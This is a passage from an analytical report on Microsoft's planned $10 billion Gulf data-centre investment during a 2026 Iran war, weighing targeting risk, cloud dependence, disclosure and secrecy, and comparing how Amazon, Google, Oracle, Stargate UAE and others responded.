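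Even good insurance would only pay for a new building. It wouldn't restore a customer's data, and the customer's own policy for lost business may also exclude war.

### Targets, dependence and secrecy

Some objections concern the plan's effect on the Gulf more than Microsoft's return. One is that more American-owned data centres give Iran more to attack. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) described the sites as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles, and warned that they can be "held hostage". If Iran wants Gulf rulers and American executives to press Washington, each additional billion dollars of fragile equipment gives it more leverage, even if it never attacks that equipment.

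Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, had warned that data centres would attract more attacks if they became hubs for military information, as Responsible Statecraft noted. Microsoft does not appear to have promised to keep armed forces out of its Gulf sites.

The reply is that the Gulf already has far more targets than Iran has weapons to hit them. An eighth Microsoft site wouldn't increase Iran's supply of drones, and spreading the same services over more sites means that each hit does less damage. This is a good answer if Microsoft uses the money to disperse existing services, but a poor one if most of the money goes to large halls of AI chips, which would add to what Microsoft could lose without providing any backup.

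Another possible reply is to defend data centres better. Jesse Marks, quoted in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), argues that data centres are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. Marks would extend the same protection to data centres. But interceptors were already running short in March, so defending more sites would leave fewer interceptors for each.

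CSIS instead suggests that the United States deter attacks by treating an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on itself. This might work against a country still at peace with the United States, but it is unlikely to do much against Iran, which American forces were already bombing when it hit Amazon. The policy could also draw the United States into a future war over an attack on a data center.

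Another objection is that resilience is a convenient sales pitch. Suppose a ministry asks Microsoft to review its systems. Microsoft correctly finds that an old server in the basement is a danger, and the ministry moves its payroll, documents and logins to Azure. The ministry is now safer from a drone but depends much more on one foreign company. A price rise, a legal order from Washington or a global fault like the one on 12 November could affect all three systems at once.

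Microsoft can reasonably reply that a basement server is also within range of Iran, and that few Gulf ministries could build and staff a comparable network of distant data centres. A government that uses Microsoft's cloud does depend on the company, but it can limit that dependence without giving up the cloud. It could have someone other than Microsoft carry out the resilience assessment, keep a backup of essential records with another provider in a standard format, and test whether its payroll can run there. If Microsoft's own assessments sometimes recommend a competitor's product, that would be good evidence that they are more than marketing, but Microsoft does not appear to have published any of their findings.

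Without a breakdown of the $10 billion, outsiders can't tell how much will go to backup capacity, how much to AI chips, or whether Microsoft has cut one country's share to pay for another's. Geo News reported that Smith's reply was partly about security.

Secrecy about locations has not worked especially well, though. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that they claimed showed the Stargate UAE construction site. The site wasn't publicly known, but two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location to Reuters. Microsoft could report each year how much it has spent, what share went on backup capacity, and how many government services passed a failover test. This would help an attacker much less than naming its buildings would.

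### What other companies did in 2026

No hyperscaler appears to have announced a withdrawal from the Gulf because of the war. The clearest sign of caution came from a specialist developer, Pure Data Center Group.

| Company or project | Position during 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Replacing damaged equipment and staying in the UAE and Bahrain |
| Google | Declined to comment in May; no announced withdrawal |
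| Oracle | Still a partner in Stargate UAE; did not answer press questions |
| Stargate UAE | First phase continuing, later phases under review |
| Pure Data Center Group | Temporarily paused investment decisions in the Middle East |
| Microsoft | Kept its plans and announced a larger total |

Amazon's decision is in some ways stronger evidence of commitment than Microsoft's, because Amazon has already lost buildings and customers' data. Its cloud chief, Matt Garman, has expressed "excitement about investing long term in that region", according to The Next Web. But general statements of support commit Amazon to little, especially in Bahrain, where it has set no date for restoring services.

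Before the war, Google and Microsoft had each planned a cloud region in Kuwait, according to Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* (2025). Google's silence in May could mean that it was reconsidering or simply that it saw no benefit in discussing its sites during a war. Microsoft was also silent in May, and it announced the $10 billion four months later.

Stargate UAE is the most informative case because its backers have started to change the design. It is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi led by G42, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia among the partners. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, the first phase will probably go ahead with extra protection against air attack. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base,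 which hosts US troops and has been attacked during the war. The first 200 megawatts were due this year.

The original plan put all five gigawatts on one campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials now expect to spread the remaining capacity across the UAE and are considering putting some of it underground. They may place the most sensitive systems, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. Its statement does not rule out a major redesign.

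These changes could be expensive. Jones reported estimates from Larry Hall, who owns a company that sells bunkers. Hall estimated that an underground data centre in the United States costs about twice as much to build as one above ground, and takes more than three years rather than one and a half to three. He has a financial interest in underground construction, but some increase in cost and time is hard to avoid. If the UAE considers the changes worth the extra money and time, then at least one government that has invested heavily in these sites doesn't expect the danger to end with this war.

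Other investors have hesitated. Mark Richards, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said decisions on Gulf projects were taking longer because of the threats, according to The Next Web. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said the war had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf". G42 and Humain said their ambitions were undiminished, but this is weak evidence because national AI companies can't move to another country. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reported the view at a June forum that major companies "aren't going to walk away", which has held up so far.

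Microsoft is therefore typical in staying, but more unusual in announcing a new multi-billion-dollar investment total for four Gulf countries during the war, when other companies were offering general assurances or nothing. Its approach may still be similar to that of Pure, which paused its decisions to learn more about the danger before committing money. Microsoft has promised a total by 2030 with no annual targets and no public list of projects, so it too can delay a building in Kuwait or Qatar for a year or two without visibly breaking its promise.
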